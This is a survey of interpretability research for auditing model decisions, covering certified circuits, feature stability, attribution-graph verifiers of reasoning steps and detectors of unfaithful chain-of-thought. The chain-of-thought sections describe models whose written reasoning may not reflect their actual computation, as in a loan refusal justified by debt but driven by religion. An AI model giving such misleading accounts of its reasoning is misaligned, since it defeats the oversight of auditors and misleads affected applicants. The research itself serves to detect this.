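The loan example shows that removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. With zero ablation and a tolerance of 0.5, the circuit with all four components gives 2. Removing debt, income, religion or tone changes the result to −1, 3, −2 or 6 respectively. Each change exceeds the tolerance, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing religion and tone together gives 2 again, so the circuit isn't subset-minimal, while the one with only debt and income is. An auditor who requires subset-minimality would therefore choose the circuit that omits religion, despite its role in the decision, unless they also require patching robustness.

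Removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never stop a circuit from working. Zero ablation doesn't have this property, since adding religion to the debt-and-income circuit changes its value from 2 to 6. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds under three conditions: the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and the nodes can take their separate values in any combination. A real network may not meet the last condition, because some activations may never occur together.

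Finding the smallest circuit is harder. One approach is to look for groups of components where any working circuit must include at least one component from each group. These groups set a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on handwritten digits, the circuit already found was exactly at this limit, so no smaller circuit could work.

### Guaranteeing that the search gives the same circuit

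Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about the search itself: small changes to the set of examples will not change the circuit. They delete each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run an ordinary circuit search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is "certified in" if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of random subsets, and "certified out" if the search omits it that often. The method makes no decision about the rest. The certified decisions then stay the same after any

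$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one change. Because the researchers estimate the shares from samples, the guarantee has a confidence of 99.9% rather than complete certainty.

This method works with GPT-2 Small, and reusing calculations between runs limits the computation to about 2.4 times that of one search. To reach the same accuracy as ordinary EAP-IG circuits, the certified circuits needed 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on the war-dates task. The researchers tuned the settings for each language task and reported the best ones, which may overstate the improvement.

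An auditor would need to see the undecided components as well as the circuit. If an edge from religion appeared in 30% of the searches, the method would leave it out of the circuit but would not certify that it belongs outside. A stable circuit can also be wrong, for example if religion and high debts occur together in every subset. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

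### How stable features are under rewording

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so Ladner and Althoff define a region of activations inside the language model. They take a sentence, reword the part before a chosen target word, and record the activations at that word for each version. They then find the smallest box that contains all these activations. If one channel has the value 1.0 for one version and 1.4 for another, the box includes every value in between. It also includes combinations of values across channels that real sentences may never produce.

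Within this box $B_k$ at layer $k$, a sparse autoencoder or transcoder (TC) is $\delta$-equivalent to the model if, for every $h$ in the box,

$$\|h - \text{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\text{MLP}_k(h) - \text{TC}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

respectively. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ means the largest error in any single channel.

The researchers also measured whether the same features stay dominant. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change, using the same Jaccard index that measures the overlap of circuits:

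$$J = \frac{s}{40 - s}$$

where $s$ is the number of features on both lists. An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.79 means about 18. For each sentence, the researchers searched the box for the point with the lowest overlap. The table gives the results, averaged over layers.

| Model and substitute | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words | Full rephrasing |
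|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

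In GPT-2's least stable layer, replacing one word could lower the SAE's overlap to 0.27. This instability doesn't show that the features are wrong, because GPT-2 predicted a different next token on 21% of the one-word rewordings, and a faithful set of features ought to change when the model's computation does. The test also used target words chosen for their many meanings, which made it harder than ordinary text would.

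The lowest overlaps may not occur for any actual sentence, either. One example is a question about how "someone could culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features on "culture" have biological labels, such as mould growth. Ladner and Althoff give "somebody" as a permitted replacement for "someone" and report that all four features can disappear from the top eight. But they found this by searching the box for a point that suppresses those features. That point may not be the activation that the sentence with "somebody" produces.

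A search can show that the overlap falls at least this far, but ruling out a larger fall requires a proof. For the proof, the researchers calculate the range of values each feature can take inside the box. A feature is certain to stay among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 others have a maximum at least as high as its minimum. For the SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three features met this condition, even after retraining.

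When Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE with a penalty on the range of errors possible inside the box, the proven bound on how far it could differ from the model at layer 6 fell by about 90%. The typical bound was still about 50, however, whereas the rewordings usually moved a channel by less than 1 from the centre of the box. The real errors may be much smaller than the bound, but a bound this high can't certify that the SAE describes the layer accurately.

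The number of features active on an ordinary input also fell, from about 74 to 14. A shorter list is easier to read, but the "top 20" must now often include inactive features.

Stable features are of little use unless the error is also small. Ladner and Althoff point out that a substitute whose features were always active would have perfect overlap on every rewording but reveal nothing about the model.

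Each proof covers a single layer and takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence on a laptop. The method gives proven bounds even for a Llama 3.2 1B SAE with 131,072 features. At its first layer, the largest error for one-word changes was typically between 0.055, the largest found by search, and 0.225, the proven upper limit. A proof about the full model would require every output that one layer can produce from its box to fit inside the next layer's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

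### What a guarantee would add to one refusal

An accuracy guarantee would be of little help in checking a single refusal, because anyone who can state the lender's rule formally can check the refusal against it directly. The guarantee would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know how often the model could break the rule on future applications.

Patching robustness comes closer to what the applicant needs. A proof might show that a circuit of debt and income nodes stays within 0.5 of the model's logit difference, whatever values the other nodes are given from versions of her application with and without the sentence about religion. If the model's logit difference is 4.0, setting those other nodes to their values without the sentence could not reverse the refusal, but if it is 0.2, the proof does not rule out a reversal. The sentence could also affect a node inside the circuit, so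 the auditor would still have to delete the sentence and rerun the whole model. Hadad and colleagues' proofs cover vision networks with at most 72 components, so a proof of this kind for a lender's language model would go far beyond them.

A guarantee from Anani and colleagues' method would give the auditor more reason to expect another team with slightly different examples to find the same circuit. A small proven $\delta$ at every layer would make it safer to use SAE or transcoder features on reworded applications, but it would not show that the dictionary contains a feature for religion.

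People still have to choose the region and the tolerance, for example by deciding whether "I was dismissed" and "I was laid off" count as the same statement in a loan application. They also have to check the labels, because verification software uses a feature's weights and activations, not its label. If a feature labelled "high debt" also responds to certain addresses, every proof about the feature remains valid, but an auditor who relies on the label may wrongly conclude that the applicant's address played no part in the refusal.

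## Can circuits tell sound reasoning steps from faulty ones?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model used sound reasoning to refuse an application, but an auditor could use weaker evidence. If a model's computation tends to look different when the model makes a mistake, a classifier could learn the difference from labelled examples and flag suspicious steps on new applications, without anyone having to read a circuit.

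Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested this idea at Meta in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. It then uses summary statistics of the graph to predict whether the step is wrong.

### One graph for each step

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct three kinds of problems: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The original model wrote the solutions, but the graphs come from a replacement model with a separate transcoder for each of the 32 layers. CRV therefore judges the original model's solutions by tracing the replacement model, which may not take the same steps.

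For each step, CRV traces the graph at the step's last token and keeps the nodes and edges responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. The statistics fall into three groups:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens.
- Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and how they are distributed over the layers.
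- Topological statistics describe the shape of the graph, such as its density and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

A gradient-boosted classifier turns these numbers into a score by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

The researchers labeled the Boolean and arithmetic steps using two checks and kept a step only if both agreed. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged the step, and a program tested whether the simplified expression still had the same value as the original. For GSM8K, they used the larger model's labels and reviewed a subset by hand. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether correct addition using a wrong number counts as right.

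In a trial on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, people agreed with the larger model 84% of the time and with each other 87% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after a first mistake, and the final data do not include those steps.

The strict labelling also removed many errors. Llama got about 23% of the 40,000 arithmetic problems wrong, or roughly 9,200, but the final data contain only about 1,900 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues note that the labelling was more likely to remove ambiguous errors. The errors in the classifier's data were therefore rarer, and perhaps clearer, than those in the model's ordinary output.

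### How well the scores separate right from wrong

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a step, so the researchers also set a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps and measured what share of the right steps it flagged. This share is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, and lower is better.

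They compared CRV with ten other methods, five that use only the model's logits and five that use its internal activations. The table gives the best result among the ten for each measure, which does not always come from the same method.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC: CRV / best other | False positives at 95% detection: CRV / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9 / 58.8 | 79.2% / 88.4% |
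| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 / 76.5 | 37.1% / 63.3% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 / 62.6 | 79.6% / 86.3% |

CRV did better than every alternative on every task. Its advantage on arithmetic was large and held as the expressions grew from five operators to ten. On GSM8K, the task closest to ordinary reasoning, CRV rated a wrong step as more likely to be faulty than a right one only seven times in ten.

These results don't depend on one kind of classifier. Logistic regression, which only takes a weighted sum of the statistics, reached an AUROC of 76.4 on Boolean problems and 73.8 on GSM8K, slightly above the gradient-boosted classifier. It reached 89.5 on arithmetic.

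### When almost every step is right

A classifier with an AUROC of 75.9 can still be poor at flagging errors. In 10,000 steps on Boolean problems, about 20 are wrong and 9,980 are right. At 95% detection, the classifier catches 19 of the 20 errors but also flags 79.2% of the right steps, or about 7,900 false alarms. Someone who checked every flagged step would find about one error per 417 steps, compared with one per 500 if they checked steps at random.

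More generally, if $w$ is the share of steps that are wrong and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,w}{0.95\,w + f\,(1-w)}$$

| Task | Errors in 10,000 steps | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 20 | 19 | 7,900 | 0.24% |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,660 | 3.0% |
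| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,440 | 7.8% |

GSM8K has the highest precision mainly because its errors are more common. The classifier itself separates steps much better on arithmetic.

False alarms also add up over a solution. If a model takes ten arithmetic steps, all of them right, and the classifier's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that the classifier flags none of them is $0.629^{10}$, or about 1%. A lender who sent every flagged solution to a human reviewer would send nearly all correct ten-step solutions.

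An auditor who can accept missing some errors could raise the threshold and check only the steps with the highest scores. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) measures how well that works, since it is roughly the precision averaged over all detection rates from 0 to 100%. On arithmetic, the gradient-boosted classifier's AUPR was 28.9%, compared with 1.2% for random scores. A random forest, also built from decision trees, reached 43.7%, so the highest scores are worth checking on arithmetic. On Boolean problems, the gradient-boosted classifier reached only 1.0%. The random forest reached 4.5%, but it could catch 95% of the errors only by also flagging every correct step.

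The classifier's precision would be higher if the model made more mistakes. The strict labelling removed errors that ordinary output contains, so the share of wrong steps in practice could be several times larger. But if the removed errors were the subtle ones, the classifier might miss more of them.

### What the classifier has learned

A general sign of faulty reasoning should appear in every task. Zhao and colleagues tested for such a sign by training CRV on one task and applying it to another. Each figure is an AUROC.

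| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The classifier's training transfers to some extent between Boolean problems and arithmetic, which both require the model to simplify an expression. When the classifier is trained on Boolean problems and tested on GSM8K, or the reverse, it scores worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance, but only because the training data then includes labelled errors from each. A classifier for loan decisions would presumably need its own labelled mistakes, and an auditor could not assume that it would detect kinds of mistake missing from that set.

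Zhao and colleagues also removed one group of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. AUROC fell from 92.5 to 88.3 without the node statistics and to 89.6 without the global ones. Removing the topological statistics, which describe the shape of the computation, lowered it least, to 90.9, even though the researchers call their statistics a "structural fingerprint". Most of the classifier's performance therefore remains without topology, but because the groups overlap, this doesn't show how well topology would do alone. Two of the global statistics, the top token's probability and the spread of probabilities, can be computed without a graph.

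The statistics also include the influence of error nodes, which represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce. High influence may mean that the model is computing something unusual, or that the transcoders saw few similar texts in training. In the second case, the classifier would be detecting a limitation of the transcoders that happens to coincide with mistakes.

The graph is also computed at the last token of a step, after the model has already written the wrong number. The graph therefore shows how the model predicts what follows the mistake rather than how it made the mistake.

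Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token before the step. AUROC fell from 92.5 to 86.0 on arithmetic and from 75.9 to 68.7 on Boolean problems, and stayed at about 70 on GSM8K. They suggest that the signs of a faulty computation are most complete once the step is finished. The model may instead partly detect the error once the wrong number is in its input. Both explanations fit the figures, and the fairly high scores before the step show that some signs of the error are present before the step is written.

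When the researchers reduced the statistics to two dimensions and plotted them, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of right steps. Some right steps lay in a region that contained no wrong ones. A step in that region is probably right, but a step in the dense group could be right or wrong, which fits the pattern of false alarms. Zhao and colleagues describe many errors as near misses, computations that closely resemble valid ones.

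### Correcting a step by changing one feature

The classifier finds correlations, so the researchers also tried to change a wrong step. Llama had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98, which led to a final answer of 105. CRV flagged the second step. The statistics behind the score included an unusually high activation in a late layer, which the researchers traced to one last-layer feature associated with multiplication.

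The researchers reran the model up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then correctly wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147. In a second case, (−(5 + (4 × 9))), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply −1 by 41 instead, which gave the right answer, −41.

The experiments show that single features can determine which operation the model performs next. They don't establish that CRV's statistics identify the causes of errors in general. The researchers report two successes but no success rate, and give no comparison with other features or with correct solutions. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so suppressing "multiply" leaves "add" as the natural alternative, whatever caused the model to multiply too early. Since the intervention changes a transcoder feature, it probably took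 place in the replacement model rather than in the original model that wrote the solution. Zhao and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### Wrong steps and unacceptable reasons

CRV predicts whether a reasoning step is correct, because that is what its labels record. In the loan example, suppose the model writes that the applicant's debts are 45% of her income when they are 35%. A classifier trained on such mistakes might flag the step. But suppose instead that the model calculates the ratio correctly, applies the lender's limit correctly, and still refuses the loan because of the sentence about religion. Every written step is correct, so even a perfect version of CRV would flag nothing.

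A flag would not give the applicant a reason either. The statistics reflect how many features are active and how strongly, but not what those features represent. Twenty active features about debt and twenty about religion could give the same numbers. To learn what went wrong, someone has to go back to the graph and interpret individual features, as the researchers did for the two arithmetic errors, which raises the earlier questions about labels and faithfulness again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later classifiers could check whether, for example, a feature for addition is active on the right numbers.

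CRV therefore identifies a statistical pattern associated with errors in a particular model on a particular task. This pattern could help people decide which steps to inspect first, provided CRV does better than methods that need less compute.

### Would a simple probe do as well?

The comparable method that needs the least compute is a probe, which reads the model's activations directly, without transcoders or graphs. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes one that adds less than half a millisecond to an ordinary run of the model. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more compute than the alternatives, and they present it as a scientific instrument, not a practical verifier.

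In their tests, probes did little better than chance. Logistic regression on a step's average activations had an AUROC of 52.9 on Boolean problems, 54.2 on arithmetic and 55.9 on GSM8K, and a small neural network did about the same. The researchers searched all 32 layers for the best place to attach each probe. On Boolean problems and GSM8K, the best layer for both kinds of probe was layer 0, which holds little more than the identity of each token. This suggests that the 31 later layers made it no easier to tell right steps from wrong ones.

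This is surprising given results elsewhere. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested linear probes for detecting false answers from three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe had an AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 1) at least 0.367 higher than the best method based on sampling several answers. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because detecting false statements about the world is a different task from detecting arithmetic errors. But it suggests that activations often contain more information about errors than Zhao and colleagues' probes detected.

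A shortage of examples might explain part of the gap. The Boolean data contain only about 250 wrong steps, and a linear probe must fit 4,096 weights, while CRV uses far fewer statistics. This explanation is weaker for arithmetic, which has 1,900 wrong steps. Averaging over a whole step might also blur a signal at a single token, but the researchers got slightly worse results when they used only the last token. A stronger test would give both methods the same amount of data at the same position and limit the probe to a few dimensions.

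The two kinds of evidence may also be related. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces attribution graphs to a probe instead of to the next token and summarises each graph in 35 statistics. A gradient-boosted model could predict a probe's accuracy at a given layer from these statistics. The result is about probe accuracy, not reasoning errors, but it suggests that a graph's shape partly reflects what a probe could read at that layer.

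### Code and retrieved documents

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, applying the same approach to computer programs. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions in Python, Java and C++, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the lines as right or wrong. The researchers built one attribution graph for each line. The classifier's AUROC was 79.9 for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++, while no baseline exceeded 60. When set to catch 95% of the wrong lines, the classifier also flagged 78–81% of the right ones, about the same share as CRV did on GSM8K.

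A classifier trained on one programming language did poorly on another, although the abstract describes the signals as robust across languages. On Python, for example, AUROC fell to 55.4 after training on Java and 53.2 after training on C++. Both scores still exceed the near-chance baseline of 51.3.

He and colleagues also repaired one program by suppressing a feature. The model had written a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it searches, but had set the upper limit to the midpoint instead of one below it. This mistake can make the program run forever. When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote the correct line. As with the arithmetic examples, one repaired program shows only that such a correction is possible.

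*CodeCircuit* extends CRV to another model and another kind of reasoning, but it is not an independent test because Zheng Zhao, the first author of the CRV paper, is also a co-first author of this one. *CodeCircuit* also does not compare its method with probes.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), from other research groups, asked a related question in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A loan model might look up the lender's policy this way. Guo and colleagues collected 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. They merged the features at each token into one node, so their graphs show how tokens influence one another.

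The graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections, and influence was spread over more tokens, whereas in wrong answers it tended to concentrate on a few. Since each token is a node, the length of an answer also affects some of these measures and could account for part of the difference. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports average differences between the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images.

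Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to classify the graphs. On average, this was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, which avoids the base-rate problem, but the share would be lower for a model that is usually right. There is again no comparison with a probe.

The researchers then used their findings to change the model's behaviour. When passages contained both relevant and irrelevant information, wrong answers depended less than right ones on the connections among the question's words. In the early layers, they therefore increased attention within the question by half and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This is an average effect, unlike a single corrected sum, and it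 supports the claim that the model had been giving the question too little weight. However, the intervention changes attention in bulk, so it doesn't confirm any particular graph.

### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

It may matter more to the applicant whether the model used the written steps than whether each step is correct. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for this, CIE-Scorer. It compares two descriptions of the same written reasoning, one from circuits and one from the model's activations while it processes the text.

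Tracing every token of a long argument would take too much computation, so CIE-Scorer first picks a few tokens in each sentence. It keeps those where the model's prediction was uncertain. It then replaces each one, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. In "her debts exceed the limit, so the risk is high", replacing "exceed" would probably have a larger effect than replacing "so". The circuit for the sentence covers only the chosen tokens.

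A neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a vector. Averaging the activations in layer 15 gives a second vector for the same sentence. The detector makes each of the two lists of vectors into a graph with one node per sentence. Edges link successive sentences, as well as sentences with similar vectors.

The score is the distance between the two graphs. Write $X_1(i)$ for the vector of sentence $i$ in the first graph and $A_1(i,j)$ for the strength of its edge to sentence $j$, with $X_2$ and $A_2$ for the second graph. The score is

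$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,\big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|X_1(i) - X_2(k)\|^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

where $\pi$ says how much of each sentence in one graph to match with each sentence in the other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between edges and vectors. The minimum is over all permitted matchings. A high score means that even the best matching leaves large differences.

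Training uses labelled examples to make the score low for faithful reasoning and high for unfaithful reasoning. If $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful example and 0 for a faithful one, the loss is

$$(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\; m - s)$$

with $m$ the smallest distance that an unfaithful example should have. With $m = 1$ and a score of 0.3, a faithful example costs 0.3 and an unfaithful one costs 0.7.

The examples come from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They cover logic puzzles (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedical exam questions (HLE-Bio). Each cell gives accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The judge is a language model that reads the written reasoning and follows a list of criteria.

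| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | Judge model | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 | out of memory |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 | out of memory |

(Another table in the paper gives almost the same CIE-Scorer figures for AQuA and HLE-Bio, but the other way round.)

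CIE-Scorer had the best accuracy and F1 on all four datasets. Its F1 lead over the best competing method was only 1.4 to 4.2 points, and the test sets seem to be small. The older methods' accuracies on TruthfulQA are all consistent with a test set of 90 examples, where one or two answers would change accuracy by a point or two. CRV is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because Zhao and colleagues designed it to find incorrect steps.

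By choosing tokens, CIE-Scorer cut peak memory to about half of CRV's and took 68% less time on TruthfulQA and 47% less on AQuA. On the other two datasets, CRV needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' chip.

The labels limit what these results can establish. Annotators couldn't see the model's computation, so they judged whether a chain of thought was unfaithful from observable signs, such as seeming to justify an answer already chosen or containing steps that didn't lead to the answer. If a model used religion in a decision but wrote a fluent argument about debt, an annotator might well label the argument faithful, and training would then teach the detector to give it a low score. Accuracy on these labels can therefore show that the detector agrees with careful readers, but not that it detects unfaithful reasoning they miss.

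It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute. The vectors that represent the written reasoning are also internal activations, and training adjusts both sides until the distance between them fits the labels. The distance is therefore a learned score, not a direct measurement of a mismatch. Accuracy fell each time Shen and colleagues removed parts of the token selection, some edges, or the network that encodes the circuits. Retraining the same detector with ordinary activations in place of the circuits would be more informative.

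The detector transferred unevenly between datasets. A detector trained on HLE-Bio did as well on LogicQA as one trained on LogicQA, but most transfers to or from AQuA kept less than half of the usual F1 score. An auditor of loan decisions would therefore again need labelled examples from loans, and could not get those labels by checking arithmetic.

### Real decisions and the people who judge them

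These studies did not test their detectors on medical, legal or credit decisions. HLE-Bio comes closest, but its biomedical exam questions have an answer key, while clinicians and loan officers often have to weigh incomplete evidence without one. LogicQA's questions come from a Chinese civil service examination and also have one right option each.

The tests of CRV, *CodeCircuit* and CIE-Scorer also measure how well a classifier agrees with labels, not how well a person judges a decision after seeing its circuit. In the research on CRV and FaithCoT-Bench, people only annotated text. A direct test would give loan officers a set of refusals, some with a planted flaw, and show half the officers the written reasoning alone and the other half the reasoning with a circuit. It would then compare how many flawed refusals each group caught and how many sound ones it rejected. The test would have to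 measure confidence separately, because a convincing diagram could make the officers surer of their judgements without making them more accurate.

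## Does circuit analysis work on the largest models and in real investigations?

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification ran out of memory on two of the four datasets in Shen and colleagues' comparison, although both consist of single exam questions. Companies now give models much longer tasks, often as agents that take many steps towards a goal, running commands or searches and reading the results before choosing the next step. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most existing methods struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

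### Long inputs and many steps

The amount to trace grows with the length of the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder has about 235 active features on an average token, so a 2,000-token loan application would have about 470,000, and a 100,000-token record of an agent's work about 23.5 million. The number of connections between positions grows faster, because an attention head can draw on every earlier position. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. If every route from one position to another through one head counts as an edge, a 20-token sentence has about 215,000 edges and the 2,000-token application has about two billion. Software would have to score these edges before pruning could discard most of them.

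An agent's output also consists of many decisions. Suppose a lender's agent looks up an applicant's credit record, writes a summary of her case and then writes "reject". The circuit for "reject" may lead back only to the summary, which already describes her as a poor risk. An auditor would have to trace the summary too, one token at a time, and perhaps the agent's choice of which records to look up. Models usually sample each token at random according to its probability and then add it to their input, so another run might have produced a different summary and outcome. Google DeepMind's team lists sampling, repeated exchanges and tool use among the reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

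Attribution graphs also need a substitute model, and a company would presumably have to train a new one for each model it releases. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of hours on one chip even for a model with nine billion parameters. Weight-sparse models need no substitute but take far more computation to train and run. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become efficient enough to compete with the most capable systems.

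### How much of a model one prediction uses

A circuit is only worth reading if a small part of the model can produce most of its behavior. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how small that part can be for ordinary text. They studied 13 Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia fragments averaging 20 words.

Each edge in their graphs carries a vector, such as what one attention head moves from one position to another. They score the edge by adding up the absolute values of the vector's entries. Starting from the output, they work backwards and keep every connected edge that scores above a threshold. They call the result a trace. They then set all other edges to zero and compare the trace's predictions with the full model's over the entire vocabulary:

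$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\big|P_{\text{full}}(v) - P_{\text{trace}}(v)\big|$$

Suppose the full model gives "reject" a probability of 0.6, "approve" 0.3 and a third word 0.1, while the trace gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the error is half their sum, 0.2.

Lowering the threshold gives a larger trace and usually a smaller error. If $s$ is the share of edges in the trace, the computation density is the area under the error curve:

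$$\rho = \int_0^1 \epsilon(s)\,ds$$

If the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the trace grew, the density would be 0.5. If the error reached zero once the trace held 5% of the edges, the density would be at most 0.05.

Most of the measured densities were near the middle of the scale. In every model, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, without a sudden drop. In OLMo 2 7B, traces with an average of 30% of the edges could recover the most likely next token but not the rest of the distribution. At the same share, a trace of the loan application, which has two billion edges, would have about 600 million.

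Density also varied from text to text, and texts with high density in one model tended to have high density in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Predicting a rare word used a larger part of the model than predicting a common one. Kervadec and colleagues found that a longer context reduced density in three of the five models they tested for this, although they generated only 30 tokens at a time. The models' uncertainty about the next word explained little of the variation in density.

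Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons do not contradict this result, because preserving a preference for one verb form over another is easier than preserving the probability of every word, as a trace must. The loan decision is closer to Arora and colleagues' case, since only "reject" and "approve" matter.

The size of a vector is also a crude guide to its importance, since a small vector may affect the answer more than a large one. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better search could find smaller traces, and that setting edges to zero may push the model outside its normal range. The experiment therefore shows that the largest edges are not enough to reproduce a model's predictions, but it does not rule out a small circuit. Kervadec and colleagues also suspect that the high density reflects redundancy, in which case a small circuit could be one of several routes to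 the same answer.

### Who writes the labels?

Even a small circuit takes a lot of work to explain. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their three circuits. A graph of a long document would need thousands of labels, so researchers increasingly leave the labelling to language models, which describe what the texts that activate a unit have in common. Google DeepMind's team considers it one of the field's successes that AI agents can now carry out some investigations by themselves.

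Describing each node isn't enough to interpret an attribution graph, however, so better descriptions don't remove the work of reading one. A labeller that saw only the texts that activate the three "digital" features in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph would have had no reason to mention the letter D. It would also need the prompt, the edges and the results of interventions. The researchers' own attempts to automate the grouping of features fell short.

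### The dispute over readable neurons

That progress has nevertheless led Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, to argue that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, which he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata had led an early attempt at automatic labelling at OpenAI in 2023.

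Cammarata's argument begins with a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a standard example of superposition, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

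Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix meanings are the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron in a language model responded to "pr" and also, apparently at random, to encoded strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

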